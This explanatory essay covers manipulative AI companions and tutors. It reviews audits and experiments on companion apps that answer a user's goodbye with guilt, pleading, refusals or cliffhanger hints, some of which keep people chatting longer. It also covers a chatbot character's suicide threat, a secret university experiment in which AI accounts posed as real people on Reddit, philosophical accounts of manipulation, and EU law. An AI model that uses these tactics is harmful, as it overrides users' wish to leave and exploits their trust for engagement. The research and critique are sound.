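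Evidence about people who chose a companion for themselves is more worrying, but harder to interpret. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared the Reddit posts of about 3,450 Replika users, from the year before and the year after they first posted about the app, with those of similar people who didn't use it. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more among the Replika users. But some people probably download Replika because a relationship has ended or their health is getting worse, and matching them with others on their earlier posts can't fully correct for that. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, people described emotional support and a chance to practise social skills, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

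The effect of these conversations may depend largely on what they replace. Dunigan Folk, who has studied how loneliness and AI companionship affect each other over time, told 404 Media that chatbots may be like "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than human company. Folk thinks the harm comes from talking to AI instead of a person who would have been more rewarding. A pupil who chats with her AI mathematics tutor instead of watching videos gives up very little, but if she used to ring a friend when she got stuck on her homework, she could lose more than she gains from the tutor, even if she enjoys every session.

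## Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

In the month-long trial of friendly chatbots, the researchers let people choose whether to say goodbye. Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their owners gain if users keep talking after they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular apps reply when users say they are leaving, and then tested the effect of such replies in experiments.

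Halfway through a conversation, it's hard to tell whether a chatbot is manipulating someone into staying, because she may want to stay. Saying goodbye removes most of this doubt, because anyone who reads the transcript can see whether the reply respects her stated wish to leave. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas calls the goodbye a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to go, which a company that makes money from engagement is tempted to exploit.

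Many people say goodbye to chatbots, even though they don't have to. The researchers searched real conversations for 60 phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. Part of that rise may be an artefact of searching whole conversations, since longer ones offer more chances of a match.

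### How six apps replied

The audit covered six of the most popular companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the first four exchanges. The researchers then sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
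|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that her absence hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing her for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something she will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Refusing to let her go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

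The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a few replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, or 374 replies out of 1,000. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the paper's counts. With 200 replies per app, the gap between Replika and Character.ai could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and PolyBuzz could not.

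The researchers included Flourish as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. It's unclear which feature of Flourish explains this result, since the app also had no paid extras and a different kind of character.

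The 37% figure covers replies of very different severity. Some, such as "You're leaving already?", are things a friend might well say out of politeness. Claims of being hurt and refusals to let the user go are harder to excuse, and they made up at most 129 of the 1,000 replies (13%).

Using GPT-4o to write the user's messages made it practical to hold 1,200 similar conversations. But a companion may respond differently to a real user who has known it for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so the rates for those apps depend partly on which characters were popular that week.

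### What people did after the reply

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

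The most effective line was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who saw it sent an average of 3.60 more messages, compared with 0.23 after the kind farewell, and stayed 82 seconds longer. The widely quoted claim that manipulation increases engagement 14-fold comes from this comparison, and counts the increase over the baseline of 0.23 messages. The multiple is so large mainly because that baseline is close to zero, as it should be when a conversation has ended.

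All five lines led people to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. But the kind farewell gave people nothing to answer, while a hint, a question or a complaint invites a response. Testing a third type of reply, such as a harmless question about whether to save the conversation, would have shown how much of the effect came from manipulation rather than the ordinary habit of answering.

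The goodbyes weren't entirely sincere, since participants sent them when the researchers told them to. But most participants probably wanted to leave by then, because they had finished the part they were paid for. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative line, and found that people repeated their wish to leave in about three-quarters of them.

Many of these people were being polite to the chatbot. When Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant replied, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others got annoyed, and one answered Jessie's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which also counts as engagement.

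### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie replied to their goodbye. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the lines' effect passed through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, a pattern that fits short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

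A mediation analysis can't prove that curiosity kept people chatting, because the researchers randomised Jessie's replies, not people's feelings. The second experiment made a simpler comparison, in which 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either the "one more thing" line or a neutral farewell.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Neutral farewell | "One more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, after 5 minutes | 50 | 68 |
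| Curiosity, after 15 minutes | 52 | 68 |
| Enjoyment, after 5 minutes | 56 | 58 |
| Enjoyment, after 15 minutes | 58 | 57 |

The line made people much more curious but didn't clearly change their enjoyment. It kept people from leaving about equally well after the short chat and the long one, so its effect doesn't depend on an attachment built over weeks.

The enjoyment questions asked whether people had felt that continuing *would be* fun or pleasant, so they measured what people expected when they decided to stay. Some may have enjoyed the extra minute more than they expected. But if the line had worked by making people expect to enjoy staying, these ratings should have risen.

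### What the company risks

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to an invented companion app and the app's reply. They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how far its maker should be legally liable. The table compares their ratings with the behaviour of the people who talked to Jessie.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0 to 100) | Legal liability (0 to 100) |
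|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Hint at something missed | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| "Leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Claim of being hurt | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

Refusals and claims of being hurt seem bad for business. They kept people for less than an extra minute, sharply raised their intention to quit the app, and made them more willing to warn others about it. The hint kept people longest and had no clear negative effect on any measure, so a company that tested all five lines would probably continue using the hint.

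The hint may still drive some users away, however. In this experiment the ordinary farewell was "Okay. That's all for now", which is rather curt for a companion and may have put some people off. Compared with a kind farewell, the hint might have raised their intention to quit. People also read the hint only once, and a user who gets the same line every night may lose patience with it.

Readers in the experiment rated the hint as more manipulative than the ordinary farewell, but they didn't hold it against the company. This seems to differ slightly from De Freitas's view, quoted in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that people aren't very good at noticing such manipulation. Noticing it may offer some protection. Curiosity did less to keep people in the conversation when they sensed an intention to manipulate them, according to De Freitas's summary in HBS AI Institute's *The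 Prompt* (2026).

### Whether anyone designed these replies

The audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't inspect the apps' system prompts or training data, and they don't determine what causes the replies.

A company could instruct its chatbot to discourage goodbyes. It could also train the model to prolong conversations, which would encourage pleading because users reply to it, even if the company never thought about goodbyes. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings seems to have contributed to flattery in a similar way. A model might also have learned these lines from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Jessie's arm-grabbing line, which came from a real app, puts the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play.

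Users also write many of the characters. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman had chosen a user-made character based on a mentally ill man in a novel she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, then became possessive, and when she tried to break up he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Because a user created the character, the company may never have planned such a reply, but it could have made the app block suicide threats.

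Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same model with and without an app's system prompt and comparing its replies to goodbyes. Company records would help even more, especially any tests of how different replies affected conversation length. Whatever the original cause, a company that finds its app pleading with users to stay and doesn't change it is choosing to keep that behavior.

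Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026) define a dark pattern as a design that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone meant it to. In November 2025, they told the chatbots in five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Linky and Replika asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark but then walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. One message per app can't show how often the apps respond this way, but it does show that some popular apps still resisted departures after the first audit, which had only Replika in common with this one.

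### Why time spent says little about enjoyment

In the experiments with Jessie, the manipulative replies made people stay longer without expecting to enjoy it more, and some typed more because they were angry. Companies often judge a product by how long people use it, reasonably assuming that people don't spend time on things they dislike. Someone who looked only at the message counts would have concluded that the manipulative replies had improved the product.

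Companion apps can also keep people using them longer in less dramatic ways. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. A person who opens it to collect her coins adds to the app's daily use whether or not she wants to talk. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed had an AI boyfriend who blocked her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. In the app's figures, an evening spent arguing could look the same as one she had enjoyed.

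Long use isn't proof of harm either. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika for signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty in stopping or leaving important judgements to the chatbot. They found at least one sign in 63% of the conversations, but evidence of harm in only 10.5%. People who donate their conversations may not be typical, and some harm won't show up in a transcript, but the gap suggests that many people rely on a companion without obvious harm.

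Developers could check for manipulative behavior directly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses an AI judge to look for cliffhangers, remarks that make users feel guilty for being away, and invitations to return that are unrelated to a task. Companies could also ask users the next day whether they were glad they stayed.

The same caution applies when a company advertises its mathematics tutor by saying that pupils now spend ten minutes longer with it. Pupils may have become more interested in mathematics, or the tutor may have started responding to every goodbye with an unfinished riddle to keep them there. A better tutor might shorten the sessions, because pupils would understand sooner.

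## When shaping someone's values is teaching and when it is manipulation

A user who says goodbye to a companion app has shown that she wants to leave, so a reply that tries to keep her there is fairly easy to criticise. A pupil who dislikes mathematics may have no view on whether she wants to love it. If she has none, she can't say that a tutor ignored her wishes by changing her feelings, but she might still object to its methods. Philosophers disagree about which methods would justify that objection.

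Four imaginary AI tutors make the disagreement easier to see. Each talks to the thirteen-year-old for a year. With every tutor, she comes to love mathematics and still does problems for fun a year after the conversations end.

The proof tutor asks her to add up odd numbers. She finds that 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16, and asks why she keeps getting squares. The tutor suggests drawing dots. After a while she sees that each new odd number fits around the previous square as an L-shaped border. A square of side n has n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 more dots than the one before it, and 2n − 1 is the nth odd number.

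The streak tutor counts how many days in a row she has practised, warns her when she is about to lose her streak, and calls her routine answers brilliant. The sad tutor says it will be sad if she stops. The slanting tutor tells her only true things, but it has a secret instruction to favour mathematics in every conversation. If she asks about careers, it describes engineers and leaves out violinists, and if she asks what to do on a wet Saturday, it suggests a puzzle.

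### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking herself what was affecting her. A manipulator can lie to her, but can also play on her desires or her tendency to go along with what other people do. Susser and colleagues think the main harm is to her autonomy. People can usually allow for influences they know about, but she can't allow for this one because she doesn't know about it.

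Guilt trips are a problem for this definition. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. He seems to have manipulated her, although she may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind. In their view, a person who sees what is going on has not, strictly speaking, been manipulated. Klenk objects that whether the father manipulated Janice would then depend on how observant she was, and that victims would seem partly to blame for not noticing.

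*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of certain standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. By these standards, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things only as far as they matter. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will let him choose the restaurant when it is her turn. She already knows what he would like to eat, and the sulking is meant to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves. An emotional appeal can also be innocent, as when someone vividly describes starving children so that a listener will care about them as much as she should.

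Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards. He compares manipulation to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. On this account, a sincere person can't manipulate anyone. Janice's father sincerely thinks that she ought to feel very guilty, so he is a counterexample to this account too. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who believes in his own emotional advertisements isn't manipulating anyone, but adds that sincere influence can be wrong for other reasons. For example, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear may be worse than one who only pretends.

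The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as many people would. Read strictly, this definition covers subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but leaves out the case of Janice, who thinks about her parents' fear before she cancels. A looser reading counts every influence that isn't a rational argument, even wearing a suit to a job interview, because one smart outfit is hardly evidence of what someone is like at work.

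On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to. Klenk first called this careless influence. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later piece, calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. Janice's father fits the definition if he would have used guilt whether or not it helped her learn anything about the dangers of New York. But so does a friend who tells a joke to cheer someone up after an exam and doesn't care whether it gives her a reason to feel better. Klenk could accept this, because on his definition manipulation isn't always wrong. He thinks parents often manipulate young children, who can't yet follow the reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. He therefore also needs an account of which cases wrong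 someone.

### How the tutors compare

The table shows whether each tutor manipulates the pupil. It uses the looser reading of "bypassing reason", because under the strict reading almost no tutor would count as manipulative.

| Tutor | Hidden influence | Making her fall short of standards | Bypassing reason | Indifference to her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | No | No | No | Depends on why the designer chose the proof |
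| Streak and praise | Praise yes, streak perhaps | Praise yes, streak perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Sad | Only if it takes her in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slanting | Yes | Depends on what the designer believes | Probably not | Depends on why the designer chose the facts |

The proof tutor does best. The pupil can check the argument for herself, and her pleasure is a fitting response to having worked it out. By Klenk's definition, though, the company would be manipulating her, even with a good proof, if it had tried fifty kinds of lesson, kept this one because pupils renewed their subscriptions, and would have kept a cartoon instead if that had brought as many renewals. She would have some reason to distrust the next lesson, even if she had little to complain about in this one.

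Unearned praise looks manipulative on every account, because it gives a pupil a belief about her work that the designer knows is false. A streak counter is harder to judge. Noggle says a psychologist is providing therapy when he conditions a patient to want to do what she already believes she has reason to do. If the pupil thinks she ought to practise but can't face it, a streak could help her in the same way. If she sees no reason to practise, the streak makes her want to practise for the sake of a number.

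The sad tutor resembles Hansel. Even if a chatbot could be sad, its sadness shouldn't determine how a child spends her evenings. But the influence is open, so under the hidden-influence account it is manipulation only if the child wrongly believes the tutor has feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other accounts that suit this case better, in which some manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a patient might take a medicine mainly because her doctor will be upset if she doesn't.

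Philosophers would disagree most about the slanting tutor, because it is the clearest example of hidden influence, yet the pupil reasons sensibly from true statements. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation. But by that standard, a designer who sincerely believes that no child needs to hear about violinists would not be manipulating the pupil, which seems too lenient toward fanatics. The pupil's best complaint is that she asked for career advice and trusted the tutor to give it, while the tutor was really trying to recruit her. That complaint holds whether or not the designer was sincere.

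No single definition of manipulation gives a convincing answer for all four tutors. Some philosophers think none could, because the word covers too many different things. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether it is wrong. The streak tutor lies about the pupil's work and the slanting tutor abuses her trust, whether or not we call them manipulative. Lawmakers need some definition, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate one will do if it picks out the forms of manipulation worth regulating.

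### Whether a good result excuses the method

If loving mathematics is good for the pupil, she is better off in all four cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her better career options and makes her more reflective. If manipulation were wrong only because it reduced people's autonomy, this teacher might have done nothing wrong, since the student ends up with more autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that we need empirical tests to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy at all.

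But most people would still think that the teacher should have persuaded the student honestly if she could. One explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. On this view there is always a reason not to manipulate someone, although a good enough result can outweigh it.

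Noggle considers whether someone may manipulate a person into a worse state to move her on to a better one that she couldn't otherwise reach. The streak tutor could do this by using streaks and flattery until the pupil knew enough algebra to enjoy it, and then stopping. Noggle thinks such manipulation may sometimes be permissible, depending on how valuable the final state is and how bad the intermediate one is.

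This excuse fails if an honest method works equally well, as it does in the imaginary example, where the proof tutor also leaves her loving mathematics. Real designers don't know in advance whether honesty will work as well, so they would have to test the honest tutor first, or at least alongside the others, before claiming that flattery was necessary.

### Consent and later approval

An adult who wishes she liked mathematics can choose a tutor that tracks her streak of daily practice. She knows how the streak works and can turn it off, so it is more like an alarm clock than a trick. But she has agreed only to what she knows about, so agreeing to streaks doesn't mean agreeing to false praise or slanted answers. False praise would probably stop working if she agreed to it, because she would no longer believe it.

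A pupil may be glad, ten years later, of a tutor she didn't choose. Her approval can't stand in for consent, because the tutor's influence may be what caused it. Suppose one tutor slants its lessons so that a girl comes to love mathematics and loses interest in music, and another does the reverse to her twin. At twenty-three, each is grateful and feels slightly sorry for her sister. Their gratitude shows that both tutors succeeded, but they would have been just as grateful with the tutors swapped, so it can't show that either tutor had the right to shape their values.

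Later approval is better evidence when it rests on a value the tutor didn't change. A young woman who has come to love mathematics may still care about honesty as much as before. If she learns everything the tutor did and doesn't object to the method, that is some evidence that she wasn't manipulated. Regret is also informative, because someone who resents how she came to love the subject does so despite loving it. But a lack of regret proves little. Researchers at Anthropic who looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude could recognise a case only if the user later regretted it, so they would have missed users whose values were distorted but who never regretted it.

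Asking her beforehand has difficulties too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. She can't know what it is like until she has done it, and it will change what she wants. Her friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes. Paul thinks some real decisions, such as having a first child, are like this. A person can't make them by imagining both lives and picking the more enjoyable one, though she can decide whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

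A girl who has never enjoyed a proof can't know what she would be getting either. Her situation is much milder than the vampire's, because a taste for mathematics develops slowly and she can stop at any point. She could agree to a month of puzzles and then decide about the next month, knowing a little more each time about what she was agreeing to. The slanting tutor takes away this choice, because the girl doesn't know there is anything to decide.

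In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard explains how someone can work towards a value that she doesn't yet grasp. A student in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull but suspect that she is missing something. She knows that her reason for listening is incomplete, because only someone who already loves the music could fully explain why she should listen. She might promise herself chocolate for staying awake, but she would be disappointed if the chocolate were all she ever enjoyed. Callard calls this aspiration, and argues that the change in the student's values is her own work, even though teachers helped her.

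This gives a better reason for accepting the streak when a pupil is trying to like mathematics, because it can then serve the same purpose as the chocolate. The slanting tutor doesn't help anyone to aspire, because the pupil is only asking about Saturday while the tutor works on her values. Callard's account is less useful for the thirteen-year-old who thinks mathematics is horrible and has no wish to change. Someone has to make her first suspect that she is missing something, and she can't have aspired to that. The proof tutor at least does this by showing her an example.

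### An experiment on people who had not agreed

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment took place between November 2024 and March 2025 (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). Accounts run with AI posted 1,783 comments (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*). The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", the symbols posters award to commenters who change their view.

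The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and they announced it to users in April (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another model had guessed posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its comments to them. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

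The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They said they had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless, that telling people would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes other critics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disputed that deceiving people in this way was low-risk. A researcher at Cornell University worried that people might stop debating on the forum if they can't trust that they are talking to people.

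At first, the university's ethics commission only gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it had no legal power to prevent publication. The university also considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the university would investigate, and that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews and would consult online communities before future experiments (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was concerned about the profiling of users.

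People who post on this forum ask others to change their minds, but they had consented only to hearing from people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. Someone who reconsiders her view of sexual violence because a survivor has described his experience is relying on the experience being real. A delta shows that the poster found a comment convincing, but it doesn't justify the experiment, because she might have withdrawn the delta if she had known that the commenter didn't exist.

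Researchers can sometimes justify studying people without their consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that the risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth it. Researchers should also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In a community, they need permission from whoever is in charge. The Zurich team lacked that permission, and the moderators say they would have refused it. It is more debatable whether another method would have worked, because downloaded posts can't show how a live reader reacts to a comment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also reports a covert experiment on live users, but the researchers built their own chatbot for it instead of entering an existing community.

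### Children, parents and the impossibility of neutrality

Parents usually consent on a child's behalf, but they may want the wrong things for her. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Adults have the right to choose their own career and religion. Parents hold these rights in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them, and violate them if they close off the choices before then. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish teenager might be content on the farm, but with so little schooling she would find it hard to become an engineer if she changed her mind.

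By this test, teaching a child to love mathematics is usually harmless or beneficial, since a pupil who continues with it can enter more professions. The slanting tutor is the exception because, besides adding an interest, it steers the child away from violins and whatever else she asks about. She might be excellent at algebra by eighteen but not know that she would have enjoyed other things.

No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for two hours a day won't also become a champion swimmer. Feinberg argued that parents should follow the child's own talents and inclinations, and give her more say as she grows up. He recognised that parents partly shape those inclinations, but the child helps shape them too from early on. A tutor could apply this by offering her several subjects, noticing which ones she returns to, and accepting it if mathematics isn't among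 them.

Parents and teachers don't worry about most of this. They take children to concerts, cheer at football matches, praise bad drawings and pull faces at vegetables they dislike, often without giving reasons and long before a child can consent. Stopping would not give the child purer tastes. If her parents never mention music, she will probably care less about it. If an AI tutor stays neutral about mathematics, the pupil keeps whatever attitudes she has already absorbed, perhaps from a teacher who laughed at her answer or from friends who think the subject is for boys. On this view, making the tutor neutral is also a choice about her values, and possibly a worse one.

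This is a good argument against the idea that shaping a child's values is always wrong, but a much weaker defence of any particular method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them, with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't make it acceptable for Jones to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the door closes. Similarly, a tutor doesn't have to lie to a pupil just because it can't avoid influencing her.

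When parents do use tricks, their influence is tolerable because the child has some safeguards. She knows her parents well, and by adolescence she can usually tell when her mother is exaggerating. Her parents will still be there when she is twenty, and will have to live with the results. She also has teachers, grandparents and friends who want other things for her. An AI tutor may lack some of these safeguards.

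### What is different about an AI tutor

A teacher might influence a few thousand pupils in a career, while an AI tutor could influence millions in a year. For any one pupil, this makes no difference to whether the tutor has wronged her. Flattery is no worse because other children are getting it too. For a whole country, it matters that they are all getting the same flattery. Suppose that 10,000 teachers each push their pupils' tastes in some direction, independently of one another, and that the pushes average zero with a standard deviation of s. The average push across all their pupils then has a standard deviation of

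s / √10,000 = s / 100

If one tutor teaches all these pupils, nothing cancels out, and the standard deviation is s. The typical push on the country is a hundred times larger, though no pupil is pushed harder. A national curriculum also pushes everyone the same way, so this is still a difference of degree. But anyone can read a curriculum and argue about it, whereas a tutor's slant is spread over millions of private conversations.

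Secrecy isn't peculiar to AI either, since a pupil can't see her teacher's motives. A school could at least publish its AI tutor's system prompt, though the prompt wouldn't reveal everything, because training also gives a model tendencies that nobody wrote down. Still, secrecy is mostly a problem that companies and schools could reduce if they wanted to.

The commercial motive is old as well, since publishers and private tutors also want to be paid, but AI changes how that motive can shape teaching. A greedy human tutor who makes a child feel guilty has at least thought of doing it. If a company trains a model to keep pupils practising, the model may start pleading with them although nobody asked for or expected that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to describe such cases. We might say that manipulation needs no intention, that the machine manipulates only in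 a loose sense, or that the designers are responsible because they didn't take enough care to prevent it. The last seems the most useful for a school with a complaint, because it identifies someone who could have acted differently. A training process that rewards only results is also a very pure example of Klenk's indifference, since it favours whatever works, whether or not it shows the pupil a reason. This is close to a difference in kind from a human tutor, because a model can behave manipulatively without anyone having meant to manipulate.

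People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinion or a fixed one, so there seemed little point in arguing. A pupil who tells her teacher that algebra is useless may hope to win the argument, and trying to win makes her think. She may not bother to argue with a chatbot. But this depends on what people believe about AI, which could change, and an AI tutor could encourage her to argue by conceding good points.

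The clearest difference in kind between human tutors and chatbots is in their enthusiasm. A teacher who has spent thirty years on mathematics gives her pupils some evidence that it can be worth loving, because she could have done something else. If she says she will be sad when a pupil gives up, she may be pressuring the pupil, but what she says is probably true. A chatbot would sound just as enthusiastic about golf if its operator changed the prompt, so its enthusiasm is no evidence that mathematics is worth loving. The proof about odd numbers doesn't depend on the tutor's sincerity, because the pupil can check the dots herself.

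## Laws and company rules on manipulative AI

A company that sells an AI tutor needs to know what the law on manipulation allows. The European Union has one of the most detailed rules. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and reading emotions in schools. Authorities can fine a company that breaks these bans up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

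The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these bans. *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the guidelines aren't binding, so courts may interpret the bans differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, a year after the bans began.

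The EU has since amended the article through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The wording on manipulation, vulnerable people and emotions stayed the same.

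### What counts as illegal manipulation in the EU

To show that a company has broken the ban on manipulation, an authority must establish four things. First, the company's AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Second, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to. Third, it does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Fourth, the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

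The Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission gives an example of a subliminal technique, which is flashing images too briefly for people to notice. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones as those that present false or misleading information. A person may be aware of the technique and still be unable to resist it. An open guilt trip can therefore count as manipulative, even though it doesn't fit some philosophers' definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

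The rule can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission says a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate them highly during training. The rule would therefore cover a companion chatbot that began to plead with users because pleading kept them talking. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

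The ban requires distorted behaviour, so a change in someone's feelings or values isn't enough. Suppose a tutor secretly slants its lessons until a girl loves mathematics and loses interest in the violin. The ban could apply only if the slanted lessons were also likely to change what she decides to do, for example by leading her to give up her music lessons. An authority doesn't have to prove that her behaviour actually changed.

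To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting her. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test the Commission takes from consumer law. When the manipulation is personalised, they can also look at a particular person, which is useful with chatbots because every user has a different conversation.

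The last requirement, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. The European Commission's guidelines add that harm is more likely to be significant if it is severe, lasting or irreversible, or if it affects children. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not qualify. The number of people affected also matters, but the effect on each individual must be significant.

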